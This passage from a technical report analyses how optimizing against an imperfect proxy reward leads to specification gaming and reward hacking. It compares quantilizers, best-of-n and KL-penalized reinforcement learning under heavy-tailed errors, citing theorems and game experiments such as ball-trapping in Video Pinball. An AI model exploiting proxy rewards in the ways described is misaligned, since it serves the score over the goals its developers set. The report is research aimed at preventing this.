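Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns the cost bound into a guarantee about performance. In its simplest form, the cost is the amount by which the proxy overrates an output, or zero if it does not. If this averages at most k under the base policy, then

mean true value ≥ mean proxy score − k/q.

Shrinking q raises both terms on the right, so the best q depends on how fast the proxy score rises as q shrinks. If any of the outputs could be overrated, some quantilizer always has the best worst-case performance.

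In the glitch example, k is about 0.0995, because one output in a thousand is overrated by 99.5 on average. At q = 0.1 the mean proxy score is 1.941, so the guaranteed minimum for the mean true value is 1.941 − 0.995 = 0.946. The actual mean true value is the same, because all the overrated outputs are in the slice and each is exactly ten times as likely as before (own calculation).

The cost bound is much more useful for rare harms of limited size than for a noisy reward model that routinely makes large errors. Suppose V is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the error follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom (ν = 2). Then k is 0.71, and the top tenth of outputs have a mean score of 4.8. The bound guarantees only that their mean true value is at least 4.8 − 0.71/0.1 = −2.3, which is uninformative because V is never negative. Their actual mean true value is 0.68 (own calculations).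 If the tail index is 1 or less, k is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Carey's own condition is weaker because it limits only the average of V − U under the base policy, so underrated outputs can offset overrated ones. The theorem then needs a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an output. Without that limit, the proxy could underrate one output below the cutoff so badly that the average stayed acceptable even if everything above the cutoff was terrible. In that case, only imitating the base policy has a guarantee. If overrating has a limit but underrating does not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the base policy or maximizing the proxy, not from anything in between.

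According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A person's everyday choices may have large distant effects, good and bad, that roughly cancel. A quantilizer could multiply the bad effects by 1/q without keeping the good ones.

### The true gain as the slice narrows

The gain formula reduces to the average of the calibration curve over the slice, minus μ:

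**true gain = (1/q) · ∫ Q(u) du − μ, with u running from 1 − q to 1.**

Narrowing the slice removes the outputs at the cutoff. This helps as long as their mean true value is below the mean for the slice, and the two means are equal at the best q. If Q has a single peak, so does the gain, and the best cutoff lies below the peak of Q.

In the glitch example, any slice wider than 0.001 contains all the glitches. They make up a share 0.001/q of it and contribute no gain. The remaining outputs have quantiles between 1 − q and 0.999, and they beat μ by (1 − q)/1.998 on average, so

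**true gain = (1 − 0.001/q) · (1 − q)/1.998.**

| q | KL divergence (nats) | Glitches in the slice | Mean proxy score | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1% | 1.9 | 0.446 |
| 0.032 | 3.44 | 3% | 4.1 | 0.469 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 10% | 10.9 | 0.446 |
| 0.002 | 6.21 | 50% | 50.5 | 0.250 |
| 0.001 or less | 6.91 | 100% | 100.0 | 0 |

All figures are this report's own calculations. The gain peaks at q = √0.001 ≈ 0.032, or at q = √ε for a general glitch rate ε. The gain is the same at q = 0.1 and q = 0.01 because replacing q with 0.001/q leaves the formula unchanged. A slice three times too narrow therefore gives the same gain as one three times too wide. Below q = 0.001 the gain stops changing, since all the glitches tie and the rule picks among them at random.

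For power-law errors that are independent of a bounded V, the gain at small q follows from the chance that an output of value v clears a high cutoff t. Write the tail of the error as P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−ν). Then

P(U > t given V = v) ≈ C · (t − v)^(−ν) ≈ C · t^(−ν) · (1 + νv/t),

E[V | U > t] ≈ (μ + ν · E[V²]/t) / (1 + νμ/t) ≈ μ + ν · (E[V²] − μ²)/t,

**true gain ≈ ν · Var(V)/t.**

Since t grows like q^(−1/ν), the gain shrinks like q^(1/ν). With ν = 2, halving the gain takes a slice a quarter as wide.

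In the Student-t case above, the formula gives a gain of 0.050 at t = 10, and the exact figure is 0.052. The gain peaks at a much lower t, reaching 0.21 with q around 0.26. It falls to 0.18 at q = 0.1, 0.07 at q = 0.01 and 0.005 at q = 0.00005 (own calculations). With errors this heavy-tailed, a developer would do best with weak selection, drawing from about the top quarter.

### The theorems on conditioning on a high score

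As q goes to zero, the cutoff t rises without limit. The two theorems by Kwa and colleagues mentioned under best-of-n describe the mean true value above the cutoff in this limit. Both assume that X and V are independent and that V has a finite mean.

In the first theorem, the mean true value returns to μ, so the gain vanishes. It needs two more conditions:

- X is *subexponential*: for two independent draws of the error, P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
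- V has a sufficiently lighter tail: t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero for some p above 1.

The first condition makes precise the rule that a very large sum comes from one extreme draw. The 2 appears because either draw could be the extreme one. Power laws and log-normal distributions qualify. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical post behind the theorems, notes that some long-tailed distributions are exceptions, but they take some work to construct.

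The proof splits the possible values of V into ranges. For ordinary values, the tail of X near the cutoff is so flat that good and bad outputs clear it almost equally often. An output could also clear the cutoff with V and X both fairly large, but heavy tails make that combination rare. The second condition ensures that outputs with V large enough to clear the cutoff by itself have a negligible effect.

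In the second theorem, the mean true value grows without bound if V has no upper limit and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero, meaning that each further unit of error becomes increasingly unlikely. This ratio tends to zero for Gaussian errors but stays at 1/e for exponential ones, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The tail of V can otherwise have any shape.

Independence is again the weak point, and Kwa and colleagues show how easily the second theorem fails without it. They take a standard Gaussian V and give outputs with V between −1 and 1 Gaussian errors with variance 4, while all other outputs get no error. The proxy is unbiased at every level of V, its errors are light-tailed, and it is exact for the best outputs. But an output that clears a very high cutoff nearly always does so through a large error, which only outputs with V below 1 can have. The mean true value of the selected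 outputs therefore stays bounded as the cutoff rises, whereas it would go to infinity if every output had errors from that same distribution.

Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is 1. Among the outputs with errors, those with V near 1 need the smallest error to reach the top quantile, and under Gaussian tails this advantage becomes overwhelming (own calculation). Their main point still holds. Making the proxy more accurate for the best outputs made selection worse, so the good result under independence depends on the proxy overrating good outputs as often as mediocre ones.

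The mean true value above the cutoff can even fall without limit as the cutoff rises, when the proxy is unbiased at every level of V. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs an example in which the error is plus or minus an amount that grows quickly as V falls, so the highest scores go to the worst outputs.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out a heavy-tailed case. V is exponential with mean 1, and the error tends to be large when V is small. An output of value v has an error above x with probability exp(−v · ((x/η)^ν − 1)), where η is the smallest possible error. Across all outputs, the error has a power-law tail with index ν. The mean true value of outputs above a cutoff t is then approximately (η/t)^ν, which goes to zero, the lowest value V can take, as t increases.

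Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster in this example. This counterintuitive result comes from measuring selection by the height of the cutoff. The fraction of outputs above the cutoff, q, is also about (η/t)^ν, so the mean true value is roughly q whatever the tail index (own calculation). At a given q, the loss of true value therefore comes entirely from the dependence. The top 1% of outputs, for example, are worth about 0.01 on average, compared with 1 for the base policy.

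Dependence between V and X is not always harmful. When they are jointly Gaussian, the mean true value above the cutoff grows in proportion to t, according to Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula. The coefficient is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U, which is positive for any proxy that correlates positively with true value. As t rises, the correlation between V and U above the cutoff approaches zero, but the mean true value there keeps increasing. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

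### What the base policy has to supply

The usefulness of the cost bound depends on the base policy. If the base policy causes a disaster 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one every time without violating the bound. *Embedded Agency* puts the problem as "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" Human behavior is only a partial answer, because much of what people would want from a very capable system is something people almost never do. If the base policy finds a good solution once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer that finds it reliably needs q near one in a billion, and the bound then allows an expected cost about a billion times the base policy's. This seems to be the most serious limitation, because it applies however accurate the proxy is.

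Other objections have better answers. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* worried that a very capable system might fill the top slice with thousands of trivial variations of one dangerous action. But the slice is measured by base probability rather than by number of actions, and splitting an action into variants does not change its total probability. An older objection is that an agent that settles for "good enough" might do so by building a maximizer. MIRI answers that a quantilizer avoids this if the base policy is very unlikely to delegate to a maximizer. The bound limits delegation to at most 1/q times its probability under the base policy.

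Repeated decisions are a difficulty for this method, as MIRI's summary also mentions. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions and picks each from the better half of its options. Any single choice is at most twice as likely as under the base policy, but a particular sequence of 20 choices can be 2²⁰, about a million, times as likely. Total harm still at most doubles if each decision does separate harm. But if the harm comes from a combination of individually harmless steps, the only guarantee is that it increases by no more than a factor of about a million. For a language model that writes one word at a time, this is a strong reason to rank whole answers instead of single words.

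Ranking whole sequences brings the factor back down to 1/q but makes selection much weaker. If a total factor of 10 is spread evenly over ten decisions, the factor per decision is only about 1.26, which is equivalent to excluding the worst fifth of the options each time (own calculation).

Errors can also make up much of the slice, as in the glitch example at q = 0.002, where they make up half. The cost bound still holds, but the true gain is only about half that of the best slice. Choosing q therefore requires some idea of how often the proxy fails badly. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting q from a generalization bound, a mathematical limit on how inaccurate a learned proxy can be on new cases. That is the right quantity to use, but a failure that affects one output in a thousand is hard to rule out from a few hundred labeled examples.

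### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested the idea in three simulated games, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit. In Mountain Car, the true goal was to get a car out of a valley quickly, and the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was supposed to move forward without falling, and the proxy was how far it leaned. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true score subtracted a penalty for doing this.

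The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human games. In all three environments, ordinary reinforcement learning on the proxy found the exploit and did badly on the true goal, and the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of all the human games, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

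This is unexpected given the theory, since Video Pinball is the only one of the three games that the guarantee covers. A shortage of data may partly explain it. The top 1% was about 38 games in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball (own calculation), and four games are very little to train a network on.

### Cutting off the very top

If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, one could discard them too and draw from, say, between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Removing the top part of a slice raises the true gain exactly when that part has a lower mean true value than the rest.

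In the glitch example, drawing from between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles removes every glitch and gives a gain of 0.495, against 0.446 for the whole top 1%. But the upper limit has to be low enough to exclude the glitches. If one output in 200 were a glitch, the same band would gain only 0.28, against 0.25 for the whole top 1%. The improvement is also small with power-law errors, because Q falls gradually. In the Student-t case, removing the top 1% from the top 10% raises the gain from 0.18 to 0.19 (own calculations).

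The *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, from a 2023 research program, plots the expected true value at each score for several kinds of error. In one example, each output's error is Gaussian with a random standard deviation, which makes the overall tail heavier. The expected true value is highest at modest scores and falls back to the average at very high ones. In another, the errors come from three heavy-tailed sources with different means, and the curve rises and falls several times. Trimming the top would not be enough there, because some scores in the middle also have low expected true value. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* had a similar doubt about drawing from the 85th to 95th percentiles, expecting that band to contain bad actions too in most cases.

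According to the report, an agent that knew the distributions of V and X would have no reason to draw at random. It would calculate which score has the highest expected true value and pick an output with that score. In the Student-t case, that score is exactly 2, around the 85th percentile, and the gain is 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the best slice (own calculation). The team did not think agents could rely on this in practice, because the answer depends heavily on prior assumptions that are hard to specify and may be wrong.

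The standard rule keeps the top scores because it assumes that errors could be anywhere. In that case, a lower band of the same width has the same cap on density ratios but a lower mean proxy score, so its guarantee is worse. Discarding the top tenth of a 1% slice without widening it raises the cap from 100 to 111. It can also sacrifice a lot of true value, V, when V has a heavy tail. With a perfect proxy and a power-law V with tail index 2 and a minimum of 1, the top 1% of outputs average 20, but only 15 without the top 0.1% (own calculation). Cutting off the top therefore makes sense when the developer has specific evidence that extreme scores are false and knows that no output could be good enough to justify one.

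### Sampling from the slice

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so a practical quantilizer has to work from samples. *Explained simply quantilizers* discusses one method, which is to estimate the cutoff from a batch of scored outputs, then draw new outputs until one exceeds it. This takes 1/q draws per answer on average. A few enormous scores do not distort the estimated cutoff, because it depends only on ranks. Its accuracy depends more on how many outputs in the batch lie above it. With a batch of 1,000 and q = 0.01, only about ten do, and the true probability that a new output exceeds the cutoff will typically differ from q by around 30% of q (own calculation).

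A simpler method is to draw N outputs and pick at random among the k with the highest scores. This preserves the cost bound exactly, even for small samples, because each draw has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so no output becomes more than N/k times as likely. Best-of-n is the case k = 1.

A small sample does not give a sharp cutoff. Picking the best of 10 outputs and picking at random from the best 10 of 100 both have a cap of 10, but the mean quantile of the chosen output is 0.909 for the first and 0.946 for the second, compared with 0.95 for a true quantilizer with q = 0.1 (own calculation).

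## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Best-of-n and top-quantile selection cap the density ratio at n and 1/q respectively, but a KL penalty does not cap it. The penalty is proportional to the average log density ratio, so a policy can make an output a billion times more likely and incur only a small penalty, as long as the output remains rare. When scores are heavy-tailed, the penalty therefore does not limit the proxy score at all.

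### The optimum

The KL-penalized optimum, introduced above, multiplies each output's base probability by exp(U/β) and rescales the result. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves in a few lines of algebra that no other policy does as well. Let Z be the base-policy average of exp(U/β), and write this policy as

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

For any other policy π, taking logarithms gives

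ln(π/π0) = ln(π/π*) + U/β − ln Z.

Averaging both sides under π turns the first two logarithms into KL divergences. Multiplying by β and rearranging then gives

**mean U − β · KL(π from π0) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π from π*).**

The left side is the training objective, and β · ln Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the only optimum.

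The optimal policy also has the lowest KL divergence of any policy with the same mean proxy score, since a policy with that score and a lower divergence would have a higher objective value. A developer may instead cap the KL divergence at a fixed value. Zhang and colleagues note that the solution then has the same form. The cap determines β. In practice, training algorithms often adjust β as they run to keep the KL divergence near a target.

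All of this requires Z to be finite. Dymetman points out that Z is always finite when there are finitely many outputs or the score has an upper limit. With heavy-tailed scores, Z is infinite for every value of β, because the outputs that score above t contribute at least exp(t/β) · P(U > t) to Z, and by the definition of a heavy tail this product goes to infinity as t grows.

When Z is infinite, π* is ruled out and no other policy is optimal either, however large the penalty. Capping every score at m makes Z a finite value, Z_m, and the optimal policy for the capped scores reaches an objective of β · ln Z_m. That policy does at least as well on the original scores, because capping never raises a score. As m rises, Z_m grows without limit, so the objective does too (own derivation).

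### A high score for almost no KL

Kwa and colleagues show that the situation is worse than a missing optimum. For any heavy-tailed score with a finite mean, they construct policies with a mean score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Set the base policy's mean score to zero for convenience. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a mean score c to aim for, and a threshold t well above c.
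2. Multiply the probability of every output scoring above t by the same factor, so that these outputs have a total probability of c/t.
3. Scale down all other outputs by a common factor, so that they have a total probability of 1 − c/t.

Outputs that score at least the threshold t appear with probability c/t, so they add at least c to the mean score. The other outputs have a mean score close to zero, as they did under the base policy. The overall mean is therefore at least about c, however high the threshold is.

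The KL divergence has one term for each group:

KL = (c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / P(U > t) ] + (1 − c/t) · ln[ (1 − c/t) / P(U ≤ t) ].

As t grows, the second term goes to zero, because 1 − c/t and P(U ≤ t) both go to 1. The first term is at most (c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t)). For a heavy tail, ln(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so this bound also goes to zero.

If the tail is exponential, with P(U > t) = exp(−t), the logarithm equals t and the KL divergence stays near c nats wherever the threshold is. With a Gaussian tail, the logarithm is about t²/2, so the KL divergence grows like ct/2 (own calculation). The policy can reduce its KL divergence by raising the threshold only if the tail is heavier than exponential.

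Suppose the scores have tail P(U > t) = t^(−3) and c = 10. Outputs above t then score 1.5t on average, so the mean score is 15 rather than the guaranteed 10.

| Threshold t | Base probability above t | New probability above t | KL divergence (nats) | Mean score | Largest possible change in mean V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.01 |
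| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | 15 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.00001 |

All figures are this report's own calculations. The last column applies when V lies between 0 and 1. The new policy moves a probability of about c/t from below the threshold to above it, so the mean true value would rise by only about c/t even if V rose from 0 to 1 for every moved output.

The best of n draws from this distribution has a mean score of about 1.35 · n^(1/3). A mean score of 15 requires n near 1,400 and a KL divergence of about 6 nats (own calculation), roughly 300 times the KL divergence at t = 10,000. Best-of-n makes no output more than about 1,400 times as likely, while the policy with t = 10,000 makes its favored outputs a billion times as likely.

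The mean score can even go to infinity while the KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this for a Student-t score with three degrees of freedom by raising the probability of a score above t to t^(−0.8) instead of c/t. For the tail in the table, the mean score is then 15 at t = 100,000 and 150 at t = 10 billion, where the KL divergence is about half a millionth of a nat (own calculation).

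Such policies can be simple. One answers normally most of the time, but about once in 900 answers it makes a trillion draws and returns the one with the highest score. Its mean score is again about 15, and its KL divergence is about 0.02 nats (own calculation). Zhang and colleagues use a selector of this kind to show that the failure also occurs with milder heavy tails, of the form exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1. Their selector picks the largest of n draws with probability proportional to 1/ln n and otherwise picks one at random. As n grows, its mutual information with the data, a measure built on KL divergence, stays bounded, but the mean of the selected draw goes to infinity.

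The result also holds for a language model that writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kwa and colleagues choose the desired distribution over whole answers, then give each next token the probability that this distribution implies, given the text so far. The KL divergence over whole answers is the sum of the contributions from each step, so if the total is tiny, each contribution is too. The proof assumes that the score depends only on the finished text, which is how reward models normally work.

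A small KL divergence does limit how far the mean of the true value V can move. Mroueh gives a standard inequality implying that the mean moves by at most √(KL/2) if V lies between 0 and 1. At 0.02 nats this bound is 0.1 for any policy, and the policy in the table moves the mean by only 0.001. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that the mean of any light-tailed V returns to μ as the KL divergence goes to zero. The proxy score can then rise without limit while the true gain vanishes, which is called catastrophic Goodhart.

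### Whether training would find such policies

The theorem proves that these policies exist but, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that training would find them. The objective has no maximum, and policies with vanishing KL divergence are only one of many families that score highly on it. They think it more likely that the mean score and the KL divergence would both go to infinity during training, in which case the true value could also grow. The outcome depends on the details of the training process.

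Training also faces a practical obstacle, because it learns from outputs that the model produces. In the row with t = 10,000, the outputs above the threshold have a total base probability of one in a trillion, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce one. Training could reach them in stages by first reinforcing moderately overrated outputs, but this would move the policy away from the base policy, and it would then have to move back to get a low KL divergence. Milder heavy tails make the obstacle much larger. If P(U > t) = exp(−√t) and c = 10, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats requires t to be near 250,000, where the base probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷ (own calculation). It is hard to see how any training run would find such an output through sampling alone.

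Still, Kwa and colleagues expect the failure in many settings where developers rely on a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. They give one case in which it is unavoidable, where the objective contains a bounded function of the mean score, such as a sigmoid, which flattens out at high values. Once the mean score is high enough, raising it further gains almost nothing, and the only way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence. All nearly optimal policies then have a true gain near zero. This argument does not apply if the sigmoid is applied to each output's score before averaging, because the scores themselves are then bounded.

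They also worry, more generally, that any successful maximization of the penalized objective leads to extremely high proxy scores. If true value and error compete for a limited resource, such as the length of an answer, increasing the error that much could lower the true value below μ. They argue that this is plausible but do not prove it for KL penalties.

Zhang and colleagues provide some experimental evidence. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a small reward model as the proxy and a KL penalty of β = 1. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which does not change the ranking of outputs. They estimated true value with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. As the policy moved away from the base policy, the transformed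 proxy score generally kept rising, but the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed.

The KL penalty did fail here, but not in the way the theorem describes. The policies in the theorem stay close to the base policy and gain nothing, whereas the trained policies moved away from it and got worse. The transformation also changes more than the tail. The eighth power turns a score of 0.5 into 0.004 and a score of 3 into 6,561, so a penalty with β = 1 becomes negligible next to the larger scores. Part of the collapse may have happened because the penalty was too weak for the new scale. Runs with β raised to match that scale would help to separate this effect from the effect of the heavy tail.

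Training can also miss an optimum that exists. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that are 1 for valid outputs and 0 for all others. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the base policy restricted to valid outputs, which keeps the variety of the base policy's valid answers. But a neural network may be unable to represent that distribution. Among the policies it can represent, those with the highest share of valid outputs tend to concentrate on a few answers. When β is small enough, even a slight gain in the share of valid outputs outweighs closeness to the base policy, so training tends toward these narrow policies. The paper's prediction is qualitative, but it suggests that even with bounded rewards, the formula for π* poorly predicts what training produces at very small β.

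### A fixed cap on the KL divergence

When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a high score using almost none of the KL divergence that a cap allows, and the proxy then provides little guidance on how to use the rest. A cap may therefore not be safer than a penalty, even though no score is high enough to let the policy exceed it.

If the KL divergence is capped at 1 nat, and the true value V is uniform on [0,1] and independent of an error whose tail is t^(−3), a policy can reach a mean proxy score of about 15 by using 0.02 nats to favor outputs that score above 10,000. Its mean true value is then about 0.86 if it uses the remaining 0.98 nats to favor valuable outputs, or 0.14 if it uses them to favor worthless ones (own calculation). The two policies' mean proxy scores differ by only about 0.7, and a slightly higher threshold could make up that difference with almost no extra KL divergence.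 The mean proxy score is unbounded under every finite cap, so no policy is optimal and the true gain is undetermined.

Kwa and colleagues go further and think the true gain would probably be near zero under a cap. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits use up more KL, so either the quality or the frequency has to fall. They argue that once the mean score is large, the AI does much better by lowering quality than by lowering frequency.

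In the power-law example this is less clear. Suppose the policy produces outputs above 1,000 in 1% of cases, which uses 0.15 nats and adds 15 to the mean score. Diverting another 0.1 nats from quality to exploits raises the threshold to 28,000 and the contribution to 420, while true value falls by only about 0.02. Keeping exploits at 0.15 nats but making them half as frequent and more extreme raises the contribution to about 1,500 with no loss of quality (own calculations), and the frequency can keep falling indefinitely. The toy model shows that optimizing the proxy gives almost no incentive to preserve quality, but it doesn't show that quality has to be lost.

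*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if the proxy is wrong, a KL limit only shrinks the set of policies over which training maximizes the wrong thing, and that correcting the score would be more direct. It also notes that some recent large-scale training runs for reasoning models worked well with no KL penalty. Those runs included rule-based rewards, which are less prone to enormous errors than a learned reward model, so they don't show that the penalty is unnecessary elsewhere.

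### Light-tailed errors

When the errors have light enough tails and are independent of V, the KL-penalized optimum gives V the same distribution that a perfect proxy would give at the same β (own derivation). The weight of an output is exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Under independence, the factor exp(X/β) has the same average at every level of V, so it cancels when the weights are normalized. This leaves the base distribution of V times exp(V/β), rescaled. The errors add to the KL divergence but do not reduce the true gain.

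The corresponding theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that the mean true value at the optimum goes to infinity as the penalty weight β goes to zero, provided that X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution. If V were bounded above, the mean would approach the highest possible value of V.

If V and X are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the true gain is the square root of the KL divergence, so 4 nats give a gain of 2 standard deviations and 16 nats give 4 (own calculation). The proxy score rises twice as much, which is the most that Mroueh's bound of √(2σ² · KL) allows for a score with variance σ² and Gaussian-like tails. For tails closer to exponential, the bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence itself. Mroueh suggests getting past the square-root limit with a base model whose reward has a heavier tail. That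 would help if the heavier tail came from true value, but if it came from errors, only the proxy score would rise.

Exponential tails count as light under the usual definition, but the limit in the theorem does not exist for them. If the error X has an exponential tail with scale b, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite for every β at or below b, so no optimum exists. The theorem therefore requires tails lighter than every exponential.

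Suppose V is uniform on [0,1] and the error is Laplace with scale 1. At β = 2, the true gain is 0.042 and the KL divergence is 0.39 nats. At β = 1.1, the gain is 0.075, but the KL divergence is 7.8 nats and the mean proxy score is about 11. As β approaches 1, the mean proxy score and the KL divergence both go to infinity, while the gain approaches 0.08 (own calculations). Best-of-n approaches the same gain with these errors as n grows.

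Independence matters at least as much as the tails. Without it, outputs of true value v get a total weight proportional to

exp(v/β) × (mean of exp(X/β) among outputs of value v),

and the second factor no longer cancels. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also treats this kind of training as an exponential reweighting, and finds that it can amplify the faults of a reward that is misaligned with true quality.

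For example, suppose V is uniform on [0,1] and the error at V = v is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 − v, so that the proxy is unbiased everywhere and most accurate for the best outputs. The second factor is then exp((1 − v)/(2β²)). When β is above 0.5, the factor exp(v/β) dominates and good outputs gain weight, with the true gain peaking at 0.04 when β = 1. When β is below 0.5, the noisier, worse outputs gain weight instead. At β = 0.25 the true gain is −0.27, whereas it would be +0.27 if the errors were independent of V (own calculations). Heavy tails do not cause this reversal, because the errors at each level of V are Gaussian.

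Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this general kind explains why too much optimization lowered true value in earlier experiments with small reward models, even though the open reward models they themselves examined looked light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world.

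### When the set of outputs is finite

The theorem relies on unbounded scores, which no real system has. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum answer length, so its outputs form a finite set, Z is finite and an optimum exists for every β. However, that optimum may still be useless, as the glitch example shows.

For β well above 1, the weight exp(U/β) is close to 1 for all ordinary outputs, which score at most 1. The one output in a thousand that is a glitch scores H = 100 and has weight exp(100/β). The odds of a glitch at the optimum are therefore about

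0.001 · exp(100/β).

The glitches reach even odds when exp(100/β) = 1000, which gives **β = 100/ln 1000 ≈ 14.5**. The change is abrupt because β is in an exponent. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, at the optimum, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. They also note that training toward this optimum leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded outputs unchanged. The glitches all score 100, so they keep their base-policy mix of good and bad, with a mean true value of 0.5.

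Only the ordinary outputs can therefore contribute to the true gain. Reweighting them by exp(V/β) raises their mean true value by about Var(V)/β, which is 1/(12β). Multiplying by the probability of getting an ordinary output gives

**true gain ≈ (1/(12β)) / (1 + 0.001 · exp(100/β)).**

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Probability of a glitch | Mean proxy score | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.3% | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
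| 30 | 0.063 | 2.7% | 3.2 | 0.0027 |
| 18.4 | 0.79 | 18% | 18.7 | 0.0037 |
| 14.5 | 2.68 | 49% | 49.1 | 0.0029 |
| 10 | 6.41 | 95% | 95.5 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 6.91 | almost 100% | 100.0 | below 0.0000001 |

The figures in the table were calculated for this report, using the exact weights instead of the approximation. The true gain never exceeds 0.004, whereas best-of-n reached 0.457 on the same problem. The optimal policy distinguishes good ordinary outputs from bad ones only when β is around 1 or less, because ordinary scores differ by at most 1. But glitches already dominate the policy by the time β falls to 14, so no value of β lets it select good ordinary outputs without being dominated by glitches.

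A cap on the KL divergence does no better. With a finite range of scores, the true gain under a cap is determined, but it is very small here. A cap of 0.79 nats gives the policy with β = 18.4, which has a true gain of 0.0037. With a perfect proxy, the gain at the same cap would be about 0.33 (own calculation).

The size of the glitch scores matters a great deal. To find the peak for any H and any glitch rate ε, write x = H/β, so that the gain is approximately

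x / (12H · (1 + ε · exp(x))).

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives (x − 1) · ε · exp(x) = 1, and substituting this into the gain gives a peak of (x − 1)/(12H). For ε = 0.001, the solution is x ≈ 5.42, whatever H is. The peak is 4.42/1200 ≈ 0.0037 for H = 100, as in the table, and 0.00037 for H = 1,000 (own derivation). Overrating the glitches ten times as much therefore reduces the peak gain by nine tenths. It would not affect best-of-n or top-quantile selection, because the ranking stays the same.

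Making glitches rarer helps little. If the rate falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, x is about 11.5 and the peak gain is still only 0.009 (own calculation). This is because the optimum depends on the logarithm of the glitch rate but on the full size of the glitch score. Removing 99.9% of the glitches therefore helps less than cutting their scores to a third.

The developer could therefore limit the scores directly. If every score above 1 were replaced with 1, the glitches would tie with the best ordinary outputs, and the peak gain would rise to 0.457 at β ≈ 0.02 (own calculation). But the developer would need to know where the range of genuine scores ends. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and they mention Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in the game score to between −1 and 1. They warn against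 clipping when the true value is also heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped profits would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

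## The three schemes on the same problem

The table compares the three schemes when V is bounded and the error X is independent of V and has a power-law tail.

| | Best-of-n | Top-quantile selection | KL-penalized optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ln n − (n − 1)/n | ln(1/q) | no optimum exists; policies with almost no KL reach any score |
| Largest density ratio | n | 1/q | no cap |
| What counts in the scores | ranks | ranks | magnitudes |
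| Proxy score in the limit | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |
| True gain in the limit | zero | zero | zero for the low-KL policies |

The bottom row is almost the same for all three schemes, so they differ mainly in how much they gain before that point and how fast they lose it. To compare them, the developer has to choose a measure of how hard each one selects, usually KL divergence.

### Large budgets at equal KL

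Best-of-n and top-quantile selection have the same KL divergence when ln n − (n − 1)/n = ln(1/q). For large n, (n − 1)/n is close to 1, so n ≈ e/q. For example, drawing from the top 1% matches best-of-271 in KL divergence.

At the very top of the scores, best-of-n then has weight n ≈ e/q and top-quantile selection has weight 1/q, so best-of-n makes the highest-scoring outputs about 2.7 times as likely as top-quantile selection does. Best-of-n takes 63% of its outputs from the top 37% of the slice and about 7% from below the cutoff, where top-quantile selection takes none (own calculations).

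The two rates derived in the earlier sections show what this costs. Write the tail of the error as P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−ν). For small q and large n,

top-quantile gain ≈ ν · Var(V)/t, with t = (C/q)^(1/ν),

best-of-n gain ≈ (ν + 1) · Γ(1 + 1/ν) · Var(V)/sₙ, with sₙ = (Cn)^(1/ν).

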